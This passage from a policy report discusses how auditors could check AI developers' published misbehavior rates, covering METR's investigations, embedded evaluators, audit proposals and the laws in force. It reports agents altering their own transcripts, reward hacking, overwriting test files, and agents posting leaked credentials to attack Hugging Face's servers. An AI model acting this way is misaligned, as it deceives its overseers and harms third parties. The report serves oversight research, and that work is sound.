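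Suppose 7% of the transcripts in the invented claim, or 140, had altered entries, and none of them were among the 30 flagged runs. If the alterations were harmless tests and the developer's definition of cheating ignored them, the rate would stay at 1.5%. If the definition counted tampering with the record as cheating, the rate would be 8.5%. If the alterations in 30 of the 140 transcripts hid a successful reward hack, the rate under the original definition would be 3%. An auditor could not choose between these figures from the transcripts alone. The developer would have to supply machine logs that the agents could not access, and auditors should report altered transcripts as a separate category.

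The investigation also shows how much the measured rate depends on the definition of misbehavior. A strict automated search found that at least 20% of the agents had expressed clear interest in altering their transcripts. Earlier estimates, based on looser criteria that also counted other ways of tampering with the scorer, were around 50%.

### METR's other work inside companies

In its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026, METR examined the risk that AI agents would intentionally cause harm inside the companies developing them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read those models' reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve non-public evidence for release.

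METR tested unreleased models from four companies, which allowed a comparison that is not possible from any system card. But METR used its own evaluations, so it measured the models independently and could not confirm the rate any company reported.

At Anthropic, METR has mostly reviewed the company's written arguments. METR's list of these reviews includes a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed in March 2026, and a section on automated research in the company's February risk report, reviewed in May. A reviewer of such a document starts from the developer's account of the evidence rather than from a set of runs they can recount. Also in March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Such vulnerabilities matter for rates that come from monitoring, such as Anthropic's figure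 of fewer than 0.01% of completions, because these rates include only what the monitor catches.

METR came closest to recomputing a company's number in November 2026, although the number measured research speed rather than misbehavior. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the real figure was higher. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

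The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. The public statement may have been wrong, and readers without the underlying figures could not tell how close Anthropic's estimate was to two. Similarly, readers told that a misbehavior rate is "under 2%" cannot tell whether it is 1.97%.

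| METR's work | Which of the five things it had | Misbehavior rate recomputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation at OpenAI | Transcripts without the developer's labels, raw reasoning, and the search terms that selected the transcripts | No |
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and their reasoning | No, METR ran its own tests |
| November work at Anthropic | None in full, but internal benchmark results and a private risk report | No, but METR recalculated a figure for research speed |

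### How METR reports redactions

In all three cases, the company had some say over which non-public information METR could publish. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained the main model, some numbers, and the method METR had used to estimate how much activity was missing from the transcripts. Without that method, readers cannot check METR's published estimate.

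As a safeguard, METR states at the top of each report that it reserves the right to tell readers whether the company redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. By this standard, a redaction matters if a conclusion depends on the missing material, regardless of how much text was removed.

METR's statements about redactions differ considerably. In the OpenAI investigation, METR wrote that the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text noted. In its November review of Anthropic's risk report, it wrote that the text described every important redaction. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a longer document published the same day as that review, discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained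 that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

That assessment took much more work than the six days at OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for over eleven weeks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the evaluators still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. They saw benchmark results, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

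METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate. Its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks. To judge which end of that range is more plausible, readers would need the redacted evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations. METR published its overall conclusions freely and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This disclosure is honest and useful, but readers still can't examine the redacted evidence themselves.

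An audit of a misbehavior rate should be easier to publish. If auditors confirmed 27 of the developer's 30 flags and found one missed case among 200 unflagged runs, a competitor could learn almost nothing from those four numbers about how to train a model. But OpenAI's redactions included some quantitative details, so auditors should not assume that a developer will treat counts as harmless. They should get the developer's agreement in advance to publish the number of runs, the number of flags and the judge's error rates.

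### The arrangements of autumn 2026

In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI moved from single visits to longer arrangements with embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer and have access to its internal systems or records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the team's six members equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

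*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's findings, though it can require redactions of certain sensitive information. Anthropic says it can't publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. The company also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish than METR.

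OpenAI followed in mid-November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Six people with employee-like access could do most of the relabeling procedure for a rate like the invented 1.5%. Whether they do depends largely on the scope of their investigation. The investigators at OpenAI had excellent access to reasoning, but none of their seven questions was about a rate. An agreement could let evaluators pick any one figure from each new system card and recount it. This would require little work from the developer, and the developer would have to prepare every figure as if someone might check it.

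Delays matter more for a reported rate than for an investigation of a past incident. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack ten days after its last visit, on the same day as OpenAI's account. But people use a new model's misbehavior rate mostly in the first weeks, to decide whether to buy or deploy the model. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by early December Gray Swan was publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra. An audit of GPT-6 Astra's rate that was delayed by three months could have appeared after customers had switched to GPT-6.2 Astra.

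Access also doesn't make a result repeatable. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If an embedded team confirms a rate but nobody outside can rerun the test, the public still has to take the team's word for it, although the team has less reason than the developer to want a low number.

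### The dispute over publication

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the private talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had spoken days later of "editorial independence".

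The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR has since reached agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the final terms evidently allow an organization to work at both, though they may still restrict individuals. Outsiders can also attack evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own that year and believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either.

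A third person told Reuters about a more basic problem, which is that the information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, leading to arguments and redactions. The November assessment at Anthropic, published a few weeks later, fits this description well.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least October 5, but that by October 8 Anthropic seemed to have moved away from that position in talks with some evaluators. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said that those it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, while it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms as they learned how its models work.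 OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can disclose when the cuts were large.

Anthropic's distinction between familiar and new evaluators is understandable, since a newcomer could misread an internal dataset and publish a mistake. But a right to correct factual errors would address that risk. A right to approve the report would also let a company block an accurate but embarrassing number, and it gives evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with the company until they have earned the freedom to criticize it.

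### Access that depends on goodwill

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. The last point is the strongest, because Anthropic can decline to renew METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor over a bad report.

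Gyges thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would disqualify METR, and quotes its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. METR says that donations fund its work and that it discloses any conflict of interest it can't remove, though it accepts model access and free tokens from companies. It took no payment for its work at OpenAI or for its assessment of research speed at Anthropic. By contrast, the outlet that published Stan's article reported that Anthropic is paying its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI firm Faculty, and that Anthropic itself said evaluation should not work this way.

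*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk. Evaluators who know frontier models well and have no connection to either the companies or their critics would be hard to find. It would matter less who the evaluators were if they published the counts behind each conclusion.

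Companies can also turn evaluators away. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, presumably AISI. AISI's December report includes tests of a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2, so if it was the same institute, the refusal did not last. Such interruptions are especially a problem for claims of improvement, because an evaluator that tested only the previous model could confirm the 6% but not the 1.5%. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for companies to meet before they embed evaluators.

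Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. A misbehavior rate with a fixed definition and a stated total is an exception. Evaluators can determine whether 30 of 2,000 runs met the definition, even if they can't determine what that implies about the model's behavior elsewhere.

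METR has been unusually open about how its dependence on companies affects its work. In a note to the OpenAI investigation, it says it knew that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced its judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made changes in response. METR stands by its substantive claims and praises OpenAI for sharing so much during a live investigation.

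There is no reason to doubt METR's findings on this account, and several of them are very unflattering to OpenAI. But readers cannot tell which passages the judgment calls affected. A recount of a published rate would leave less room for such pressure if the evaluator and the company agreed which numbers to publish before either knew the result.

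## Who should get access: proposals and legal powers

METR could work inside OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies agreed. Several proposals from 2026 would replace such private deals with standard levels of access, accredited auditors or legal duties. Most of them address questions other than misbehavior rates, such as whether a model has dangerous abilities or why a group of agents attacked a company. The access needed to answer those questions may not be enough to check whether 30 of 2,000 coding runs involved cheating.

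### Access levels for invited evaluators

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers of large models, calls on them to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels, which they believe match the standards named in the Code:

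| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, sometimes with reasoning | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as word probabilities | Substantial | A significant jump in ability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | All internals, and the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result | "More innovative" |

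These levels mainly rank access to the model, but recomputing the 1.5% in the invented example requires the labeled transcripts. Without them, an evaluator at AL3 could inspect every weight and still be unable to recount the 30 flags. Charnock and colleagues would also have developers share internal evaluation results, but a developer could do that with a table of percentages. Replication requires the snapshot, which evaluators could query at any level, as well as the environment code, the grader and the sampling protocol.

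Charnock and colleagues partly recognize this problem. They note that evaluators could better validate reported results if they knew the developer's evaluation methods, and that lasting access to one version of a model helps with replication. Their access levels would be much more useful for checking rates with one small addition, which is that developers at every level would supply the transcripts and test code behind any figure they publish. Even an evaluator at AL1 could then recount the cases behind the 1.5% figure.

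They also treat time as a separate kind of access, ranging from none before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The relabeling sample for the invented claim has 230 transcripts. If each is 10,000 words long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 19 eight-hour days to read them all. Evaluators with less than a week would have to leave most of the reading to an AI judge.

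### Auditors who verify a company's claims

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors use non-public information to verify companies' claims about safety and security. They list unintended model behavior among the four kinds of risk that audits should cover. A published cheating rate would therefore fall within the scope of their audits.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions. At AAL-1, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine more of the organization. They recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At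 AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

For the invented claim, an AAL-1 auditor might relabel a sample of transcripts and take the developer's word that the list of 2,000 runs was complete. An AAL-2 auditor might also check the list against server records and interview the staff who overrode the AI judge. An AAL-4 auditor would have to show, perhaps using the sealed hardware described earlier, that nobody had altered the transcripts or swapped the model. All three auditors might confirm the same 1.5%, so they should state the assurance level next to the number.

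Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's findings to lapse automatically when its assumptions stop holding. That rule would suit a product like Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards Anthropic changed in July and again in August 2026. An auditor who had confirmed a cheating rate in June would have had to check it again after each change.

Only accredited auditors would do this work. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would oversee them, modeled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already do similar work and would gain influence under such a system. That is a reason to have someone else set the accreditation rules, but it does not weaken the case for audits.

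Developers already use some lighter arrangements. For experiments that outsiders would struggle to run, OpenAI has used what it calls methodology review. Outside assessors examine the methods and evidence and point out gaps, as METR did in 2025 for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. A reviewer of the invented claim could notice that the developer had never defined cheating, or had changed the tasks between models, but could not confirm the count without the transcripts. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, also describes "robustness" assessments, in which outsiders test safety claims with methods they choose. These are independent measurements, so they can't confirm the developer's number either.

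### Finding out why a rate changed

On July 28, 2026, METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents, in which independent researchers would ideally lead the work or at least review it in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access that METR thinks they would need. Each item would also help with the invented claim:

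| Access on METR's list | Use for the invented claim |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved | Rerunning the test on both the new and the previous model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | Recounting the runs, or repeating them |
| Interviews with staff | Learning which prompts and runs the developer dropped |
| AI classifiers run over the training data | Checking whether the model trained on similar tests, and how often cheating earned a reward |
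| Ablations, which remove part of the training data to see what changes | Finding out which training lowered the rate |

METR's list is the fullest in any of the proposals. An investigator who had everything on it, plus the labels and the judge's prompt, could probably both recompute and replicate the 1.5%. But METR asks for transcripts *or* environments, and someone checking a rate needs both. The list is meant for investigations after an incident, when everyone already knows that the agents misbehaved, so investigators can concentrate on the cause and don't need a total. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, but nobody could turn those into a rate.

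Doing everything on the list would also take a lot of time and computing power. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and few developers would retrain a frontier model to explain a fall from 6% to 1.5%. METR's investigation at OpenAI began the day after it published the list, and the investigators could not run the main model.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine how a model developed during training, and not only the finished version. Apollo describes three kinds of assessment:

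- checkpoint evaluations, which test intermediate snapshots
- data inspections, which examine the training examples, environments and recorded attempts
- process reviews, which examine what the developer noticed during training and how it responded

A process review could reveal a problem that recomputation and replication would miss. Suppose the developer runs its cheating test during training, sees a rate of 6%, and adds training examples of honest behavior on very similar tasks. It repeats this until the rate is 1.5%. The count is correct, and an outsider who reruns the test gets the same result, but the model may cheat as often as before on other tasks. Reviewers could see from a log of the developer's decisions how many times it had adjusted the training in response to the test. Apollo worries about this kind of repeated adjustment even when each step is reasonable, but acknowledges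 that nobody yet knows how much is acceptable.

Checkpoint evaluations would be easier to start. The evaluator could send the developer a fixed set of tests to run on its snapshots and get back the transcripts. Apollo argues that this need not delay a release, because the assessment can happen while training continues. For the more sensitive data inspections, Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two similar snapshots that behave very differently.

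Apollo wants outsiders to look mainly for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It thinks developers are already well equipped and motivated to find reward hacking that interferes with training. They probably are, but they have much less reason to publish an unflattering rate. Apollo intends to carry out training-run assessments itself, so it stands to benefit if they become standard.

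### Testing without an invitation

Anyone with an account can test a public model without asking its developer. But a test of whether an agent will break into a grader can look like attempted hacking, and the developer might suspend the researcher's account or sue for a breach of its terms. Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors", legal protections for researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices. They want governments and developers to provide these protections while still allowing injured people to claim compensation.

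A safe harbor would admit more people than any other proposal here, but it would not give them anything the developer keeps private. They could measure cheating with their own tests, as Gray Swan does, but they could not recompute or replicate the 1.5% figure.

Public tests would make this protection more useful. *Toward a public science of model behavior* notes that public benchmarks such as SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench let independent researchers check developers' claims about their models' abilities, and it makes a similar case for measuring behavior. If the developer had measured the 1.5% on a public benchmark and disclosed its settings, any researcher could try to replicate it, though the benchmark could still leak into training data.

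| Proposal | Who gets access | Recompute the 1.5%? | Replicate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues' access levels | Evaluators working with the developer | Only if the information includes labeled transcripts | Only with the test code and protocol |
| Brundage and colleagues' audits | Accredited auditors | Yes, with more certainty at higher levels | Yes, if the audit covers the test code |
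| METR's list | Independent investigators, after an incident | Yes, with the labels | Yes, with the environments |
| Apollo's training-run assessments | Specialist evaluators | No, unless the developer adds the transcripts | Partly, on intermediate snapshots |
| Safe harbors | Any researcher who follows good practice | No | Only if the test is public |

### A few evaluators or many

Goyal and colleagues describe a range of possible systems, from a few embedded evaluators with deep access to many independent auditors with limited access. In some of their experiments, more queries made up for less access to a model's internals. This would not help with recomputation, because extra queries produce new runs and the auditor needs the old ones.

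A few embedded evaluators could establish whether the 1.5% figure is correct. However, nobody else could see the evidence, so the evaluators' mistakes might go unnoticed. A small team also can't check every number in a system card, and the developer may know which ones the team is likely to choose.

Many outsiders with ordinary access could test whether the low rate holds for other tasks, and no single group's blind spots would matter much. But small studies of rare behavior give erratic results. Suppose 20 university groups each do 200 independent runs, and the true cheating rate is 1.5% for every group. On average, one group would see no cheating, and there is about an even chance that at least one would find a rate of 3.5% or more. Journalists could report either result accurately and still mislead readers. If the groups used the same definition and pooled their 4,000 runs, they would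 get a 95% interval of about 1.2% to 1.9%.

Having both embedded evaluators and outside researchers would be best, with the outsiders' results guiding the embedded team. If university groups found that the new model often cheated on tasks with a time limit, embedded evaluators could pull all such tasks from the 2,000 transcripts and check whether the developer's judge had missed the same kind of cheating. The outsiders could not run this check themselves, and the embedded team might not think to run it without their results.

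### What applies in December 2026

The European Commission has the broadest powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act let the Commission request information from providers and access to their models, including source code. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

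The Commission could probably use these powers to get all five things needed to check the invented claim. But it would have to connect the request to the provider's legal duties or to a systemic risk, and it is not required to check any particular rate. Outside researchers cannot use these powers. The Code of Practice gives evaluators a more definite role, but its standard of "appropriate" access leaves much room to dispute whether they should get transcripts.

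California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

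Incident reports are unlikely to help outside researchers verify misbehavior rates. Goyal and colleagues note that California defines a critical safety incident narrowly, in terms of death, injury, and catastrophic risk from behavior outside an evaluation. They also note that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger a mandatory report. The 30 cheating runs in the invented claim would fall outside this definition both because they did too little harm and because they happened in a test.

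The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Whether an auditor could use the law to demand the 2,000 transcripts will depend on what the audit has to cover.

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to hire auditors sooner, by December 31, 2026, under the voluntary accord that President Trump signed with companies in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so they may have to choose auditors before knowing what standards the auditors will apply.

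### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create two kinds of outside review. LegiScan lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill. Curi wrote in September that people in Washington did not expect quick action and that the White House preferred to let the industry police itself.

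The first kind of review is an annual audit of every large developer, meaning one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its published safety framework, and could demand any records, systems or staff interviews "reasonably necessary" for that purpose. The developer could require the auditor to read material on the developer's premises and could forbid copying.

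The auditor's power to check the 1.5% figure would therefore depend on what the developer's framework said. If the framework promised not to release a model that cheats in more than 2% of coding runs, the auditor would have to examine the figure to judge whether the developer had kept its promise, and could reasonably ask for the transcripts, code, protocol, reasoning and snapshot. If the framework did not mention cheating, the developer could refuse to provide them. This would give developers a reason to leave numbers out of their frameworks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would write the detailed rules, could counter this by requiring frameworks to include numbers.

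The second kind of review applies to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a verification organization licensed by the Under Secretary. The organization would report at least every six months on whether the developer was adequately controlling catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Cheating on coding tasks is far less serious, but a verifier might treat it as evidence of whether a model would evade human control. Verifiers would propose their own methods when they applied for a license, so they could include a recount of published rates.

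Several of the bill's terms would improve on the private deals METR has had. The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not influence its wording first. The report would have to describe any material limit on the verifier's access. Officials could challenge redactions they considered too broad, and a developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This is the closest any of these instruments comes to requiring replication, but it applies to the verifier's findings, not to rates in a system card.

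The bill also prohibits developers from knowingly making inaccurate statements or giving a false impression in the reports they must publish with new models. Deliberately comparing a 6% cheating rate under a broad definition with a 1.5% rate under a narrow one could well count as giving a false impression, but only if the rate concerned something the report had to cover, such as the results of a catastrophic risk assessment. Statements made reasonably and in good faith would be exempt.

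*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The objection about records is strong for misbehavior rates. The bill would require developers and verifiers to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years, but its reporting and verification sections don't require a developer to keep every transcript from its own tests. If the developer had deleted the 1,970 unflagged runs before an auditor arrived, the auditor could do little more than confirm the other 30.

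Licensed verifiers would also be immune from most lawsuits over harm from the models they assess, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This immunity is quite different from the safe harbor that Brundage and colleagues recommend. It would protect verifiers from lawsuits by people a model had injured, but it would not protect a researcher whom a developer threatened to sue for uninvited testing.

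If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the first annual audits would be due by January 2028. The licensing rules would be due around July 2027, and very large developers would have up to a year after the first suitable license is issued to hire a verifier. The bill could also replace the state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of a clause limiting what states can require, so Illinois's audits might never begin.

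None of these laws, bills or commitments appears to require anyone to verify a published misbehavior rate. The most that they offer is a power to demand the evidence for some other purpose:

| Instrument | Who can demand evidence | Which of the five things |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, with experts it appoints | Probably all five, if relevant to legal duties or systemic risk |
| EU Code of Practice | External evaluators of companies that signed | The snapshot and information about it, to an "appropriate" degree |
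| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No outside auditor | None for outside researchers |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent auditors, from 2028 | Depends on the scope of the audit |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (proposed) | An auditor the developer hires | All five, if the safety framework relies on the rate |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier (proposed) | A licensed organization the developer hires | All five, if relevant to catastrophic risk |
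| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | Depends on the contract |

### Choosing and paying the auditor

The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose and pay both their auditors and their licensed verifiers. For the annual audits, it bars developers and auditors from holding a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. But a developer could replace a strict auditor with a milder one the following year. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts to prevent this, along with public disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

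Donations are one alternative, and they already fund METR, which raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But donors may not want to pay for routine recounts of the numbers in system cards every few months.

Waiting periods would also exclude some people who know how to do the work, such as an Anthropic employee who, Curi reports, recently left for METR. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. They would have the expertise and no wish to flatter each other, but developers would be least willing to show their transcripts to rivals.

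A levy on developers would be a better way to fund audits of their reported misbehavior rates. The FRONTIER Act already includes a similar fee on large developers, which covers the cost of their registration. The government could assign an accredited auditor to each developer, so that developers have no say over who checks their rates. The auditor would choose which published rates to recount.

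## Commercial, privacy and security objections, and release in tiers

Developers would resist giving some evidence even to an auditor assigned and paid by the government, sometimes with good reason. Transcripts can contain research methods, customers' secrets and working attacks, and evaluators can fail to keep the material they hold secure. But each objection applies to only part of the evidence behind a reported rate.

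| Objection | Evidence it mainly applies to | Evidence it mostly leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Environment code, raw reasoning, unreleased snapshots | Sampling protocol, counts |
| Privacy | Transcripts and reasoning from real users | Grader code, sampling protocol, snapshot |
| Hazard | Transcripts of successful attacks, snapshots without safeguards | Sampling protocol, most coding transcripts |
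| Leaks by evaluators | Anything that leaves the developer's premises | Anything auditors read on site |
| Punishing honest developers | The published rate | Evidence that only auditors see |

### Trade secrets

The commercial objection is strongest for training environments and raw reasoning. Training environments show which skills a developer chose to teach and how it rewarded them, and competitors can use reasoning traces to copy a model. Ordinary transcripts can also reveal methods. During the investigation at OpenAI, one researcher told METR that the agents' training had sometimes involved collaborating with other agents. A competitor who read the agents' 70,000 messages could study the results of that training without having to run it. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees a model's word probabilities may even be able to work out its size.

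Some contracts protect much more than this. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. They treat everything an unreleased model writes, and any work a tester produces with it, as confidential, and they require OpenAI's written approval before publication. A tester who confirmed 27 of the developer's 30 flags on an unreleased model therefore could not publish that result without permission. The terms also apply to individual snapshots, so results from a near-final version could stay confidential after the finished model is released. Stan mentions a less strict contract, seen by Reuters, which says that the companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without consent.

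The sampling protocol should be easy to release, because a competitor learns very little from the number of attempts per task. Token budgets may be an exception. In its published quotations, METR replaced the sizes of agents' budgets with phrases such as "[large budget]", presumably because OpenAI considered the sizes sensitive. A developer with this concern could state that both models had the same budget without disclosing its size.

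### Privacy

People discuss their health, debts and relationships with chatbots, and removing their names does not make these conversations anonymous. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches after replacing users' names with numbers, and reporters at The New York Times soon identified one user from her searches. Agents' transcripts could expose more private information, because an agent may open emails, customer records and files about people who have never used the product. The European Board for Digital Services, a group of EU regulators, wants safeguards for personal data and users' privacy when researchers access platform data.

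Users' privacy is the strongest of the five objections when rates come from real use, such as OpenAI's replays of ChatGPT conversations. It hardly applies to the invented claim, because the developer's 2,000 runs were tests, and their transcripts contain personal data only if the developer built the tasks from customers' files. Developers should not cite users' privacy as a reason to withhold transcripts of tests they wrote themselves.

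### Hazardous material

In the transcripts that METR read at OpenAI, one agent found two working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the other agents. It later discovered that it could make Hugging Face's servers reveal their files by uploading a malicious dataset. Someone who obtained these transcripts during the attack could have joined in. Transcripts of safeguard tests pose a similar risk. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how AISI's testers used a reusable attack pattern to get GPT-5.5 to produce prohibited cybersecurity content. Anyone with the transcripts could copy that pattern.

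The danger often fades quickly, though. Hugging Face had locked the agents out by July 13, 2026, and six weeks later METR published a detailed account of how they got in. Most cheating on coding tests is harmless outside the test. A transcript of an agent overwriting a test file exposes a weak grader but no way to attack anyone. The developer could withhold the few dangerous transcripts from the public and still release the other 1,900 or more.

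### Evaluators who leak or get hacked

Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely but point out that someone who reviews several companies could pass on know-how without meaning to. This is hard to prevent because it can happen without anyone transferring a file.

The threat from hackers is better documented. In August, METR (2026) described two security incidents. In March, a researcher put an AI-written app online with a flaw that disabled its login check. An attacker asked an agent running there for its access key, then spent three weeks using up about $600,000 of free credits on public models. In May, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer exposed a database of unpublished results. METR had meant the database to hold only non-sensitive material, but it contained some transcripts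 from sensitive models. An outside researcher reported the bug. Attackers had probed that part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken anything.

METR was already taking precautions by February, when it described using codenames for unreleased models and allowing only the researchers evaluating a model to see its outputs (METR, 2026). This kind of separation limited the damage in March, because the researcher had no access to sensitive material, but it failed in May because sensitive transcripts were in the wrong database. The May incident is good evidence for the developers' objection, since it put at risk the material that an auditor of a misbehavior rate would need. It is also a good reason for auditors to read sensitive transcripts on the developer's machines and keep no copies.

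### Punishing the developers who look hardest

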